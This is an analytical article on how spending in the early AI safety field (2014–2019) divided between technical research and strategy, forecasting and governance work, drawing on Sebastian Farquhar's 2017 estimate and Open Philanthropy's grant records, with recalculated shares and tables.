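# Technical research versus strategy and forecasting spending in early AI safety, 2014–2019

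## Technical, strategy, forecasting and governance work in the field of 2014–2019

AI safety is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. Between 2014 and 2019, a small community worked on the most extreme version of that problem, which is that people might lose control of machines more capable than they are. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) calls this subject AI existential safety and defines it as preventing AI from posing risks to humanity morally comparable to extinction or worse. The community grew quickly after the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* lists a conference in Puerto Rico, an open letter and the founding of OpenAI under 2015. Under 2016, it lists the decision by Open Philanthropy, a large foundation, to make AI safety one of its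 focus areas.

Some people in early AI safety tried to work out how to make AI systems safe. Others studied when those systems would arrive and what governments and companies should do about them. Descriptions of the early field usually focus on the first group, and critics often say it produced too much theory and too few experiments. How much of the field's money and staff went to forecasting and strategy is a separate question, as is whether counting that work affects the criticism.

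### The kinds of work

Technical research is work on how to design, train, understand or verify AI systems so that they are safe. Theoretical research uses mathematics or conceptual analysis, while empirical machine-learning research trains or tests real learning systems. Jan Leike did both kinds early in his career.

Leike wrote a doctoral thesis under Marcus Hutter on AIXI, Hutter's mathematical model of a fully general agent. AIXI starts with every computable hypothesis about its environment and gives each an initial weight of roughly 2<sup>−n</sup>, where n is the length in bits of the shortest program that expresses it, so simpler hypotheses count for more. The agent revises the weights as observations come in and takes the action with the highest expected reward under the weighted hypotheses. No computer could run AIXI, but, as Leike said in an interview for the Future of Life Institute,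 "you can actually prove things about it". In 2015 Leike and Hutter published a theorem about the initial weights, which depend on the programming language used to write the hypotheses. With an unlucky choice of language, AIXI initially expects, with high confidence, that departing from some fixed routine will lead to disaster. As long as the routine keeps yielding a little reward, the agent sticks to it and never gathers the evidence that would correct the mistake.

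*Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) reported the experiment, which 80,000 Hours' *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher* (2018) lists as a collaboration between OpenAI and the AI company DeepMind. Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error against a numerical reward, which a programmer ordinarily writes. In this experiment, people watched pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour and picked the better one. A neural network learned to predict their choices, and the agent then trained on those predictions instead of a hand-written reward. With about 900 comparisons, the team trained a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a task whose reward is hard to write by hand.

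Strategy research is work on what people and institutions should do about advanced AI, as opposed to how to build it safely. A typical question is whether tighter regulation in the United States and Europe would lower the risk of catastrophe, or raise it by giving an advantage to states with laxer safety standards. Luke Muehlhauser gives this example in *Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far*, an account of Open Philanthropy's grants from around the end of 2020. He calls the problem "sign uncertainty", meaning that one does not know whether reaching the goal would be good or bad, let alone how good. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute used the term "macrostrategy" for research this general on how present actions affect humanity's long-term prospects.

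Forecasting is work on when and how AI capabilities will develop. In 2016, Katja Grace of the research project AI Impacts and her colleagues asked machine-learning researchers when they expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Taken together, the 352 replies gave a 50% chance of this happening within 45 years. When the question was instead about automating every occupation, the replies put the 50% mark more than 120 years away, although the two events are nearly the same.

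AI governance, as Muehlhauser defines it, covers the norms, policies, laws, politics and institutions that will affect what AI does to society. The term includes both research on these things and attempts to influence them. For example, a study of export controls would examine which chips and chipmaking machines one country could withhold from a rival, and whether doing so would slow the rival down or push it to make its own. Muehlhauser's list of helpful governance work includes Khan's 2020 analysis of semiconductor supply chains, which provides some of the groundwork for such a study but appeared just after the period.

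The export-control study could equally be classed as strategy. The boundary is unclear, and people who count grants or staff draw it in different places or ignore it. It is therefore safer to count strategy, forecasting and governance together as non-technical work, and to exclude the outreach, ethics research and rationality training that some of the same organisations also funded.

### The organisations and their funders

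At the start of the period, almost all the work took place at two institutes. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley that grew out of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, did theoretical research on idealised agents, later known as agent foundations. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which Bostrom founded at Oxford in 2005 and which closed in 2024, worked mainly on macrostrategy and did a little technical research. In the best estimate for 2014, spending is split almost evenly between technical and non-technical work because it is split almost evenly between these two institutes. AI Impacts, much smaller than either, specialised in forecasting.

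Groups that entered the field later focused more on machine learning. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and co-author of the standard AI textbook, launched the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley in 2016 to do academic technical research. DeepMind, a London company that Google bought in 2014, and OpenAI, which Elon Musk and Sam Altman backed from its founding, both set up safety teams. These teams were small, but they had access to engineers and computing power that MIRI and FHI lacked.

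The field had two main funders. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit led by the physicist Max Tegmark, awarded a round of research grants in 2015, mostly with Elon Musk's money. Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, gets most of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It became the field's dominant donor within a couple of years of its first grant.

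### The claim that early AI safety was mostly theory

The usual claim is that early AI safety was mostly theory and that it neglected experiments with machine learning. Leike comes close to saying the second part in *The Evolution of AI Alignment Research Over a Decade*, a post from May 2026. Leike remembers a field of "maybe a dozen people", for whom it was a side gig, and says the number willing to run deep-learning experiments was "tiny". Leike was in the field at the time, as a theorist. But the account describes the field "more than 10 years ago", before the middle of 2016, so it leaves out more than half of the 2014–2019 period.

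Others criticise the research itself. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) is a set of interviews with people in the field, many of whom criticised MIRI. Four interviewees objected to too much theory and too little experiment, mostly in past research, and two of them singled out MIRI's reliance on idealised models such as AIXI. Nobody from MIRI was available for interview, which the interviewer concedes is "especially problematic". Four people is also a small number, though MIRI did work in the way they described. Their objections do not show how much of the field MIRI made up.

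The usual account of the field's origins is compatible with the complaint but gives little information about how much work of each kind was done. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces the field to philosophers, naming Bostrom and MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky, and then to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper that turned their worries into a technical agenda. That agenda had five items, including reward hacking (a system scoring well on its reward without doing what its designers wanted) and safe exploration (learning by trial and error without doing damage). Researchers can run experiments on both. If *Concrete Problems* marks the field's turn to technical work, that turn came less than halfway through the period.

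Richard Ngo, who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, describes a partial shift towards "a more pragmatic and empirical approach" that began around the founding of OpenAI, in the second post of *What just happened?* (2026). Ngo's main evidence against the view that the field consisted of theorists, given in the opening post, is that MIRI received less than a tenth of what Open Philanthropy gave to AI safety in 2017. Ngo concludes that MIRI became "a small, niche part of the field that it had founded". However, most of the rest was a single $30 million grant to OpenAI, which did a great deal besides safety. University groups also did some theory, so MIRI's small share does not show that theory received a small share.

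Ngo also rejects the word "neglected", arguing that the early conceptual work was the valuable part and that moving away from it was the mistake. In *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology*, Ngo (2026) calls Open Philanthropy's push to engage with the concepts of mainstream machine learning "a significant mistake". Ngo now works on agent foundations and admits that one could see this as special pleading. Daniel Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's technical safety grants, took the opposite view at the time. He wrote in 2017 that agent foundations "has not gained much support among AI researchers", and gave this as a reason for keeping MIRI near its existing size. Leike and Ngo could agree on every figure for 2014 and still disagree about whether anyone neglected anything, because counting can show how much theory and how few experiments there were, but not what the right amount would have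 been.

Paper counts give a further reason for doubt. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review, reports an emphasis on empirical validation across the safety literature, with purely philosophical research as one category among several. *Whose Safety?* (2026) puts agent foundations at 17.6% of safety papers in 2020, the year after the period ends, compared with 55.9% for interpretability and other attempts to understand models. Its shares are unstable for any year with fewer than 50 papers, and neither paper was meant to describe the community around MIRI and FHI.

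None of these people discusses strategy research, and it is not obvious that they should. If the claim concerns only technical research, FHI's macrostrategy budget is irrelevant because it does not change the ratio of theoretical to experimental work. If the claim concerns the whole field, counting non-technical work lowers the shares of both theoretical and experimental research, which makes "mostly theory" harder to defend and "neglected experiments" easier. In a looser sense of "theory", a philosopher's essay on the long-term future is as theoretical as anything MIRI produced, so counting strategy work makes the field look more theoretical. Determining which effect is large enough to matter would require recalculating the shares with real figures.

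### Why spending, commitments, staff and papers give different shares

A commitment is money that a funder promises, often for several years, while spending is what the recipient uses in a given year. In *Changes in funding in the AI safety field*, a 2017 guest post for AI Impacts, Sebastian Farquhar assumed that winners of the Future of Life Institute's 2015 grants spent nothing in 2015, 37% in 2016, 31% in 2017 and the remaining 32% later, since money takes months to pass through a university's offices. Under this assumption, a $1 million grant adds $1 million to commitments in 2015, but adds nothing to spending until 2016, when it adds $370,000. Because much of this money was for technical research, a list of commitments makes 2015 look more technical than the work then under way, and makes 2016 and 2017 look less so.

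Some money also passed through intermediaries. A strategy centre at FHI received money from Musk and Open Philanthropy through the Future of Life Institute. Someone adding up grants might count this money twice, or credit it to a funder better known for technical grants. Farquhar counted the centre under FHI, but warned that other cases of double-counting might remain.

Staff numbers differ from spending because people cost different amounts. AI Impacts very loosely estimated the cost of a researcher at a company at $300,000 a year, including overheads and computing. When someone on a small non-profit salary moved to OpenAI, the cost of their work could rise about tenfold, which would increase the technical share of the field's spending even if the amount of research stayed the same. Several key researchers moved from non-profits and universities to companies in 2016. Members of new strategy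 groups, such as a team at Yale on the global politics of AI, mostly drew little or no salary, so they added to staff counts but very little to spending.

A list of names counts part-time researchers the same as full-time ones, as with Leike's dozen people with a side gig. Counting full-time equivalents (FTEs) corrects for this, where one FTE is one person's full working time for a year. Farquhar estimated that OpenAI and Google Brain, Google's other AI laboratory, each had between 0.5 and 1.5 FTEs working on safety at the end of 2016, and the wide range shows how much guesswork the conversion involves.

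Paper counts are the least direct measure of spending. A machine-learning team may publish several papers in a year, while a strategist may spend the same year on one book, or on private advice to officials that produces no publication. From late 2018 MIRI kept most of its new research private by default, so it published less although its staff kept working. The boundary of the field also depends on the measure. Farquhar counted people who explicitly thought of themselves as working on AI safety, and left out those who studied verification or transparency for other reasons, along with everyone in near-term AI policy. A literature search does not reveal researchers' motives, so it includes many of those Farquhar left out, most of whom run experiments.

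## An itemised estimate of spending, 2014–2017

In early February 2017, Sebastian Farquhar published an estimate of how much the AI safety field had spent each year since 2014, and on what. Farquhar worked at the Centre for Effective Altruism, an Oxford charity that promotes using evidence to do as much good as possible, and wanted to see how the field set its priorities and where it might have blind spots. Farquhar also released the underlying spreadsheet, which has 45 lines, each with a budget for every year, so anyone can check the sums and recompute the shares.

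### How Farquhar built the estimate

The estimate covers organisations "explicitly working to reduce existential risk from machine superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than people. Some described themselves this way, and people in the field suggested others. Where an organisation worked only partly on AI safety, Farquhar estimated the relevant part of its budget from its mix of projects. Farquhar left out verification research, which would have raised the technical total, and near-term AI policy work, which would have raised the non-technical total.

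The quality of the figures varies. MIRI's come from a budget it published for a fundraiser, and FHI's come from a conversation. For companies, Farquhar guessed how many people worked on safety, partly by talking to some of them, and multiplied by $300,000 a year. DeepMind's $1 million for 2016 therefore represents a little over three researchers, and OpenAI's $0.45 million represents one researcher working full-time on safety and another half-time.

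Farquhar tried to count money in the year the work took place. For almost all of the Future of Life Institute's 2015 grants, this meant assigning 37% of each grant to 2016 and 31% to 2017. Stuart Russell's grant of $342,727, for example, adds about $127,000 to technical spending in 2016 and $106,000 in 2017.

The 37% probably comes from the institute's own payments. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI 2015 Annual Report* (2016) lists spending of $2.9 million for 2015, of which 89% went to research grants. That is about $2.6 million, or 36% of the $7.1 million awarded. Farquhar seems to have counted this first instalment in 2016. A year may be too long a delay, since most projects were due to start by September 2015, according to the Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*. If the work was done as the payments were made, strategy's share of spending in 2015 would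 be 24% rather than 28%, and its share in 2016 would hardly change.

### A growing budget and a shrinking share

Farquhar's results are below, in millions of dollars. The last row is a calculation from the others.

| | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical research | 0.95 | 2.35 | 4.66 | 5.66 |
| of which universities | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.22 | 1.48 |
| of which companies | 0.00 | 0.70 | 1.60 | 2.10 |
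| of which non-profits | 0.95 | 1.65 | 1.84 | 2.08 |
| Strategy | 0.80 | 0.93 | 1.50 | 2.14 |
| Ethics, outreach and rationality training | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 1.29 |
| Total | 1.75 | 3.28 | 6.56 | 9.09 |
| Strategy as a share of the total | 46% | 28% | 23% | 24% |

Farquhar's strategy category includes AI Impacts, which did forecasting, and a Yale team that studied the international politics of AI, so it closely matches non-technical work as a whole.

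Between 2014 and 2016, strategy spending nearly doubled, but its share of the total halved because technical spending grew almost fivefold. Most of the fall in share came in 2015, when MIRI's spending rose by $0.7 million and companies' spending rose from nothing to $0.7 million, while FHI's main budget stayed at $0.8 million. Over the two years, strategy accounted for about 15% of the increase in the field's spending, and companies accounted for a third.

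The fall in strategy's share could partly reflect company researchers' high salaries rather than a change in effort. Excluding companies, strategy's share of spending still fell, from 46% in 2014 to 36% in 2015 and 30% in 2016, so high salaries explain some of the fall but not most of it.

The small recovery in 2017 is much less certain. Farquhar called the 2017 figures "a very loose guess", and the increase in strategy spending comes almost entirely from an expected jump in FHI's main budget, from $0.7 million to $1.3 million. Without that jump, strategy's share would have fallen again, to about 18%.

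### What Farquhar counted as strategy

FHI's main budget and its Strategic AI Research Centre made up $1.2 million (80%) of the $1.5 million that Farquhar assigned to strategy in 2016, and all of the strategy total in 2014 and 2015. The strategy share therefore mostly reflects spending by one Oxford institute, and more than half of that institute's 2016 figure comes from a conversation. FHI's own account of its money can be used to check these figures separately.

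The remaining $0.3 million went to eight small projects, most of which received a single grant, from the Future of Life Institute. They included work by the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, to model how people might build superintelligence, and a Stanford study of how to manage the economic transition to AI.

The estimate lists AI Impacts at $0.02 million, about 0.3% of the field's spending. *New funding for AI Impacts* (Grace, 2015) lists income of $49,310 from the Future of Life Institute and $8,700 from FHI, enough for one part-time researcher until September 2016. Farquhar's schedule spreads the larger grant over 2016, 2017 and later years, but Grace planned to use it in the twelve months from September 2015, which would put about $33,000 of it in 2016, nearly twice Farquhar's figure. The sum is too small to affect the total, but it illustrates Farquhar's warning that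 the schedule is wrong for individual grants. The AI Impacts line also excludes any forecasting that FHI did, which is counted in FHI's budget.

Some of the small projects look technical. Harvard's David Parkes received $200,000 to apply mechanism design to AI. Mechanism design is the branch of economics that designs rules, such as those of an auction, under which self-interested participants produce a good result. The project's abstract, in the Future of Life Institute's *Mechanism Design for AI Architectures*, is about groups of AI systems that learn by reinforcement. One of its two problems is the multi-armed bandit, a standard mathematical model of learning which of several options gives the best reward. Research on designing AI systems to behave well together is technical on most definitions. A Cornell project on computational complexity and a Michigan project on AI threats to the financial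 system, led by a computer scientist, are also doubtful cases.

The Strategic AI Research Centre is a larger problem because it had much more money, with a grant of $1.5 million. FHI ran it jointly with Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). The Oxford Martin School's *£1 million grant for research into long-term impacts of artificial intelligence* (2015) describes the centre's purpose as "policy and technical research" and its planned team as computer scientists, mathematicians, philosophers and policy analysts. However, the abstract quoted in CSER's notice of the same title (2015) is about the strategic implications of powerful AI and the policies that might reduce its risks. Farquhar had good reason to classify the centre as strategy, though probably not all of its spending belongs in that category.

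The same goes for the rest of FHI. Farquhar describes its work in 2014 as macrostrategy "with limited technical work", yet the spreadsheet lists FHI's whole main budget under strategy. One exception is a grant to FHI's Owain Evans, listed separately as technical, for algorithms that infer what people value from their imperfect choices. Conversely, Farquhar classed all of MIRI's budget as technical, while noting that MIRI, like FHI, also did a good deal of outreach.

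### Errors in the published figures

Farquhar wrote that strategy budgets grew "at about 20%" in 2016, but in the table they grew from $0.93 million to $1.50 million, which is 61%. The spreadsheet lines also add up to $1.50 million, so the error is probably in the sentence. Excluding the small new projects does not explain the difference, because FHI and its research centre together grew by 29%. Farquhar revised the post on 7 February after comments from a colleague, Owen Cotton-Barratt, and may have corrected the numbers without correcting the sentence, but this is a guess. If growth was 20%, strategy's share in 2016 was about 18%. On either figure, strategy grew more slowly than technical research, which doubled.

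The ethics and outreach rows appear to be swapped in the published table. The table shows outreach rising from $0.17 million in 2016 to $1.10 million in 2017, and ethics falling from $0.19 million to $0.16 million. In the spreadsheet, the ethics projects add up to $0.17 million and $1.10 million. Farquhar also describes outreach projects as small, which fits the spreadsheet better. The swap does not affect strategy's share because neither row counts as strategy spending.

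Two lines of $0.5 million each make up most of the corrected ethics row for 2017, and they may belong under governance instead. One is for work on value alignment and policy at Cambridge's Centre for the Future of Intelligence, and the other is for a new programme at Carnegie Mellon University about which Farquhar had few details. If both belong under governance, the non-technical share for 2017 rises from 24% to 35%, a larger change than any other single uncertainty in the forecast would make.

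The forecast total for 2017 is $9.09 million in the table and $10.5 million in the accompanying chart. The Center for Applied Rationality, a non-profit that teaches reasoning skills, had not published its 2017 finances, so Farquhar left its entry open in the table and assumed $1 million for the chart. Farquhar does not explain the remaining difference of more than $0.4 million. Strategy accounts for 24% of the smaller total and 20% of the larger.

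Farquhar also wrote that more than 50 organisations had AI safety programmes in 2016, but the spreadsheet has only 34 different names on its 45 lines. Those lines add up to the published totals, so the mistake doesn't affect the spending figures.

### Testing the 2016 share

The spreadsheet omits three winners of the Future of Life Institute's 2015 awards, which together received about $323,000: Peter Asaro's study of legal liability for autonomous machines, Heather Roff's study of autonomous weapons, and a conference on AI and the future of work. Farquhar may have regarded them as near-term policy, although the spreadsheet counts the Stanford project on the economic transition to AI as strategy. It also omits an award of $277,435 over three years for research by the economist Robin Hanson, which Open Philanthropy's *George Mason University* dates to June 2016.

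The assumed cost of a company researcher is harder to judge. Metz (2018), in the New York Times, put DeepMind's 2016 costs at $138 million for 400 employees, or $345,000 each, including people who did no research. Farquhar's $300,000 was supposed to include overheads and computing, much of which Metz's figure seems to leave out. Quartz's *This is how much Google is spending on cutting edge AI research* (2017) lists similar staff costs, plus a separate fee of £41.1 million for items such as property and computer systems. Adding the fee brings the cost to roughly $480,000 per employee. OpenAI spent less per employee. According to The Independent's *AI researchers earning over $1m at non-profit organisations*, it spent about $11 million in its first year and employed 52 people in 2016, or about $210,000 each. Some of the 52 probably joined partway through, so a full year of one person's work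 cost more.

Farquhar's dating of DeepMind's spending is also doubtful. Farquhar mentions in a footnote that most of DeepMind's safety researchers arrived at the very end of 2016, so the estimate of $1 million for that year is too high. The true figure may have been closer to the $0.4 million that Farquhar gives for 2015.

The table below recalculates strategy's share for 2016 with one change at a time. Nobody has published the technical part of FHI's 2016 budget as Farquhar defined it, so the quarter and the half are only illustrations.

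| Change to the estimate | Strategy's share in 2016 |
|---|---|
| No change | 23% |
| Company researchers cost $480,000 each | 20% |
| Company researchers cost $210,000 each | 25% |
| DeepMind's safety spending stays at its 2015 level | 25% |
| The Harvard, Cornell and Michigan projects count as technical | 21% |
| A quarter of FHI and its research centre counts as technical | 18% |
| Half of FHI and its research centre counts as technical | 14% |
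| The missing grants count as strategy | 25% |

The share falls to 10% with every change that lowers it, including the half of FHI, and rises to 29% with every change that raises it. Both combinations are unlikely, and the uncertainty about FHI matters more than any mistake in the published table.

Strategy's share of spending fell from 23% in 2014 to about 10% in 2016 if half of FHI's work was technical throughout, and from 46% to between 18% and 29% if none of it was. Only FHI and MIRI had any spending in 2014, so the doubts about companies and small grants do not apply to that year.

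Defining non-technical work more broadly gives it a much larger share of spending. In *Time to spend more than 0.00001% of world GDP on human-level AI alignment*, Andrew Critch used Farquhar's data to count about $5 million a year for technical research, across 24 projects, and $4 million for "related efforts", across 20. The related efforts include recruitment as well as qualitative studies, and make up 44% of the total. That total matches Farquhar's forecast for 2017, in which strategy alone receives 24%. Much of the difference is spending on ethics, outreach and rationality training. Critch also considered Farquhar's idea of alignment research "much more liberal" than the usual one, so a stricter definition would exclude some of the technical projects too.

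### Why strategy spending lagged

Farquhar thought non-technical funding had fallen behind because the "pipeline" for new workers was harder to specify and improve than the technical one. A student who wanted to do technical safety research could take a doctorate in machine learning. Strategy had no equivalent, so Farquhar suggested setting up a master's or doctoral programme at an existing university. Without one, the field might lack people to advise policymakers on long-run strategy, or to keep safety teams in contact with each other and with other AI researchers.

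The comments under the post give this explanation some support. One reader wanted an equivalent of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* for strategy, and asked, "What even is AI strategy research?" Another agreed that nothing quite like it existed and suggested that FHI's strategy centre might write one. The centre was still working out its own questions at the time. In *AI Researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt*, published more than a year after the centre won its grant, Kumar (2016) writes that Cotton-Barratt and two colleagues had drafted three outlines for the centre's research agenda, covering whether power would end up with one actor or several, how quickly AI might pass human ability, and which directions in AI research were riskier.

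But strategy's share would have fallen even if FHI had found all the trained strategists it wanted. A third of the field's growth between 2014 and 2016 came from companies, and every company line in the spreadsheet is for a technical research team. DeepMind and OpenAI could hire safety researchers from the same labour market as their other staff.

Cotton-Barratt, who was director of research at the Centre for Effective Altruism and also worked at FHI, discussed the estimate in *Optimizing AI Safety Research*, a 2017 interview with the Future of Life Institute. Cotton-Barratt counts studies of the field itself as strategy, because they help to "steer resources" towards work that would otherwise be scarce. On this view, Farquhar's estimate was strategy research. The spreadsheet also lists Cotton-Barratt's own grant for deciding which safety projects deserved money under strategy, at $0.04 million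 for 2016.

That grant was for building a model of how much good extra resources would do. According to the abstract in the Future of Life Institute's *Decision-relevant uncertainty in AI safety*, the model assigns probabilities to different dates for human-level AI and to different designs for it. It also allows for diminishing returns, so that each additional dollar spent on a problem achieves less than the one before. The researchers planned to estimate the inputs from existing forecasts, expert judgement and the record of past attempts to prepare for new problems. After a workshop in June 2016, Cotton-Barratt decided that the model should also distinguish futures in which one actor gains a decisive advantage through AI from those in which nobody does.

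Max Dalton, another colleague at the centre, built a mathematical model to complement Farquhar's figures. The model relates the money and people devoted to a safety problem to the progress made on it, and he built it partly to compare the benefits of funding strategy and technical research. *Returns Functions and Funding Gaps* (Dalton, 2017) explains the underlying idea that the value of extra funding changes as an organisation receives more.

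A simple example, not taken from Dalton, shows why Farquhar's shares matter to such a comparison. Suppose progress in each kind of work grows with the logarithm of spending, so that every doubling of the budget brings the same gain. The value of an extra dollar is then inversely proportional to the amount already spent. With $4.66 million going to technical research and $1.50 million to strategy, an extra dollar would achieve about three times as much in strategy if the two are equally important. If technical research is three times as important, an extra dollar would achieve about as much in either.

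Nobody in the interview gives a numerical answer to the comparison, and the discussion shows why that would be difficult. Technical projects suit the model best because their results are easier to observe. A better method of reinforcement learning can visibly make a machine safer, whereas nobody can easily measure how much a study of arms races lowers the risk. The comparison is harder still if Farquhar's explanation for the lag is right and strategy groups could not find suitable people. Extra money would then have achieved little until they could, and a small budget would not show that the next dollar was unusually valuable.

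## What grant records show, 2015–2019

Farquhar's estimate ends with a forecast for 2017. Open Philanthropy's records are the most detailed for 2018 and 2019, because the foundation publishes the amount of each grant and often its reasons for making it. In a post on the foundation's AI governance work, Muehlhauser lists every grant the foundation made at least partly for its effect on governance, and guesses how much of each one supported that work. Twenty of the grants date from 2015 to 2019, and 17 from 2020 alone.

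Two of the twenty grants dominate any total. In 2017, Open Philanthropy promised OpenAI $30 million over three years, and in 2019 it promised $55 million over five years to found the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. Governance received either most of the foundation's AI money or very little of it, depending on how one counts these two grants.

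### Muehlhauser's bands

Muehlhauser sorts grants into three bands by the estimated share for governance: under 35%, between 35% and 90%, and over 90%. He chose the cutoffs for convenience and calls the estimates "just guesses". Some grants, such as those to FHI, support research on several kinds of catastrophe, and he says the portion for governance is typically unknown.

Multiplying a grant by the low and high ends of its band gives the minimum and maximum amounts for governance. For example, a $1 million grant in the middle band contributes between $350,000 and $900,000. The table gives both amounts for ten of the twenty grants.

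| Year | Recipient | Band | Amount | Governance money (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Future of Life Institute, for its grants round | under 35% | $1,186,000 | $0–0.42 |
| 2016 | George Mason University, for Robin Hanson | over 90% | $277,435 | $0.25–0.28 |
| 2016 | Future of Life Institute | under 35% | $100,000 | $0–0.04 |
| 2016 | AI Impacts | 35–90% | $32,000 | $0.01–0.03 |
| 2017 | OpenAI | 35–90% | $30,000,000 | $10.50–27.00 |
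| 2017 | FHI | under 35% | $1,995,425 | $0–0.70 |
| 2017 | Future of Life Institute | under 35% | $100,000 | $0–0.04 |
| 2018 | FHI | under 35% | $12,250,810 | $0–4.29 |
| 2018 | Future of Life Institute | under 35% | $250,000 | $0–0.09 |
| 2019 | CSET | over 90% | $55,000,000 | $49.50–55.00 |

The sums below leave out the other ten grants. Six of them are in the top band:

- Yale, for Allan Dafoe's research on the politics of AI (2017)
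- the University of California, Los Angeles, for Parson and Re (2017)
- the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, for work by the former Navy secretary Richard Danzig (2017 and 2018)
- the Wilson Center, which ran AI seminars for congressional staff (2018)
- FHI, for Dafoe (2018)

The grant to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2016) and a renewal for AI Impacts (2018) are in the middle band, and two grants to the careers charity 80,000 Hours (2018 and 2019) are in the lowest. Most of the omitted money was probably for governance, so the sums are somewhat too low. The omission matters little if the grants to OpenAI and CSET are counted, but a good deal if they are excluded.

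The bands also cover only governance, which is one part of non-technical work. According to Open Philanthropy's *AI Impacts — General Support (2016)* (2017), AI Impacts planned to spend its $32,000 on "strategic questions", so the whole grant was for non-technical work, though at most 90% of it counts as governance. The difference is trivial for a grant of that size, but it matters for FHI, whose macrostrategy work was non-technical but not governance. If FHI spent all of the $1,995,425 in Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — General Support* (2017) on non-technical work, the maximum for 2017 rises by $1.3 million.

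FHI's 2018 award is harder to classify. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — Work on Global Catastrophic Risks* describes a package of up to £13.4 million over three years for AI, biosecurity and macrostrategy. The largest parts were for a training programme led by Owen Cotton-Barratt and for staff in biosecurity and AI governance. Biosecurity is neither technical AI safety nor AI strategy, so a low band for governance does not imply a high share for technical research. The $12.25 million includes only what Open Philanthropy had committed when it last revised the figure, in January 2021, and the rest of the package depended on hiring.

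### Governance money by year

Adding up the table by year gives these totals, in millions of dollars.

| Year | Minimum | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 0.00 | 0.42 |
| 2016 | 0.26 | 0.34 |
| 2017 | 10.50 | 27.73 |
| 2018 | 0.00 | 4.38 |
| 2019 | 49.50 | 55.00 |
| Total | 60.26 | 87.87 |

The minimum of zero for 2018 is an artefact of which grants the table includes. Both 2018 grants in the table are in the lowest band, but three of the omitted 2018 grants were almost entirely for governance.

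The gap between the two totals is $27.6 million, and OpenAI accounts for $16.5 million of it. That is slightly more than the combined value of the eight grants in the table other than those to OpenAI and CSET.

Open Philanthropy's giving on AI risk totaled $1.19 million in 2015, $6.56 million in 2016 and $43.2 million in 2017, according to a dataset of the field's history compiled in 2026. On these figures, governance received at most 35% of the total in 2015, about 5% in 2016 and between 24% and 64% in 2017.

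The range for 2015 is Muehlhauser's lowest band, because that year's total consists of one grant to the Future of Life Institute. The low share in 2016 is more reliable. The Center for Human-Compatible AI, Stuart Russell's technical group at Berkeley, received $5.6 million that year, which leaves at most about $0.65 million for the omitted grant to the Electronic Frontier Foundation. Even if that grant was that large and 90% of it was for governance, the 2016 share would only reach 14%.

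### What the OpenAI grant paid for

The wide range for 2017 comes from Muehlhauser's uncertainty about OpenAI, which was then a non-profit. Open Philanthropy (2017) explained that most of OpenAI's work was on advancing the state of the art in AI. The grant was for general support, so OpenAI could spend it on any of its work.

Open Philanthropy funded OpenAI mainly to gain influence there. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, joined OpenAI's board, where he and one other member were to oversee its work on safety and governance. He planned to visit about once a week and argue for alignment research, "intensive analysis" of future policy problems, and high-quality basic research. Open Philanthropy expected the partnership to do more good than the money itself, and thought OpenAI could become extraordinarily important if AI transformed the world within 20 years.

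Much of the grant could count as governance given these aims, since a seat on the board of a leading AI developer is a direct way to shape how it behaves. But even 35% looks high given what OpenAI's staff did. Farquhar estimated that OpenAI spent $0.45 million on safety research in 2016, out of total spending of about $11 million. Governance work worth 35% of the grant would have cost $3.5 million a year, nearly eight times as much as that safety research. If only 5% of the grant supported governance, the share for 2017 falls to between 3% and 5%, before adding that year's omitted grants.

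Muehlhauser describes the bands as the fraction that supported governance rather than "other kinds of work at the grantee", which suggests he counted what the staff did. He probably also gave some weight to the board seat, because 35% is hard to reach without it. His post lists several OpenAI reports among the useful analyses of where AI might be heading, so the company produced some governance research during the grant.

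The part of Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant that was not for governance does not belong under technical safety research, because much of it would have paid for making AI systems more capable. Counting the full $30 million as AI safety and then subtracting governance would overstate how much Open Philanthropy gave to technical safety.

### The share over the whole period

No single source gives Open Philanthropy's total for 2015–2019 on a consistent basis, but it was at least $106 million. The totals for 2015 to 2017 add up to $51 million, and CSET adds another $55 million.

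*Open Philanthropy's AI grants*, a 2022 analysis, fits a straight line to the foundation's annual giving on AI from 2015 to 2021. Its forecasts for 2025 and 2030 imply that the foundation gave about $216 million over those seven years in 2020 prices, an average of about $31 million a year. The foundation gave about $80 million in 2021, so it gave at most roughly $140 million from 2015 to 2019.

The table below combines these limits with the governance estimates. It counts only grants that Open Philanthropy files under AI risk, so it excludes FHI's 2018 award and the small general grants to the Future of Life Institute. The lowest share is the minimum governance estimate divided by the $140 million total, and the highest is the maximum estimate divided by the $106 million total.

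| Grants included | Governance share of Open Philanthropy's AI giving, 2015–2019 |
|---|---|
| Everything in the table of grants that is filed under AI risk | 43–79% |
| Without OpenAI | 45–74% |
| Without CSET | 13–56% |
| Without either | 0.5–7% |

The last row understates governance because the omitted grants have the largest effect there. If the six grants in the top band averaged $500,000, the share would be between about 5% and 20%. Adding FHI's 2018 award would raise the maximum to about 25%. Farquhar estimated that strategy received 23% of the whole field's spending in 2016. Excluding its two largest grants, Open Philanthropy therefore probably gave non-technical work no larger a share of its spending than the field as a whole did, and possibly a smaller one.

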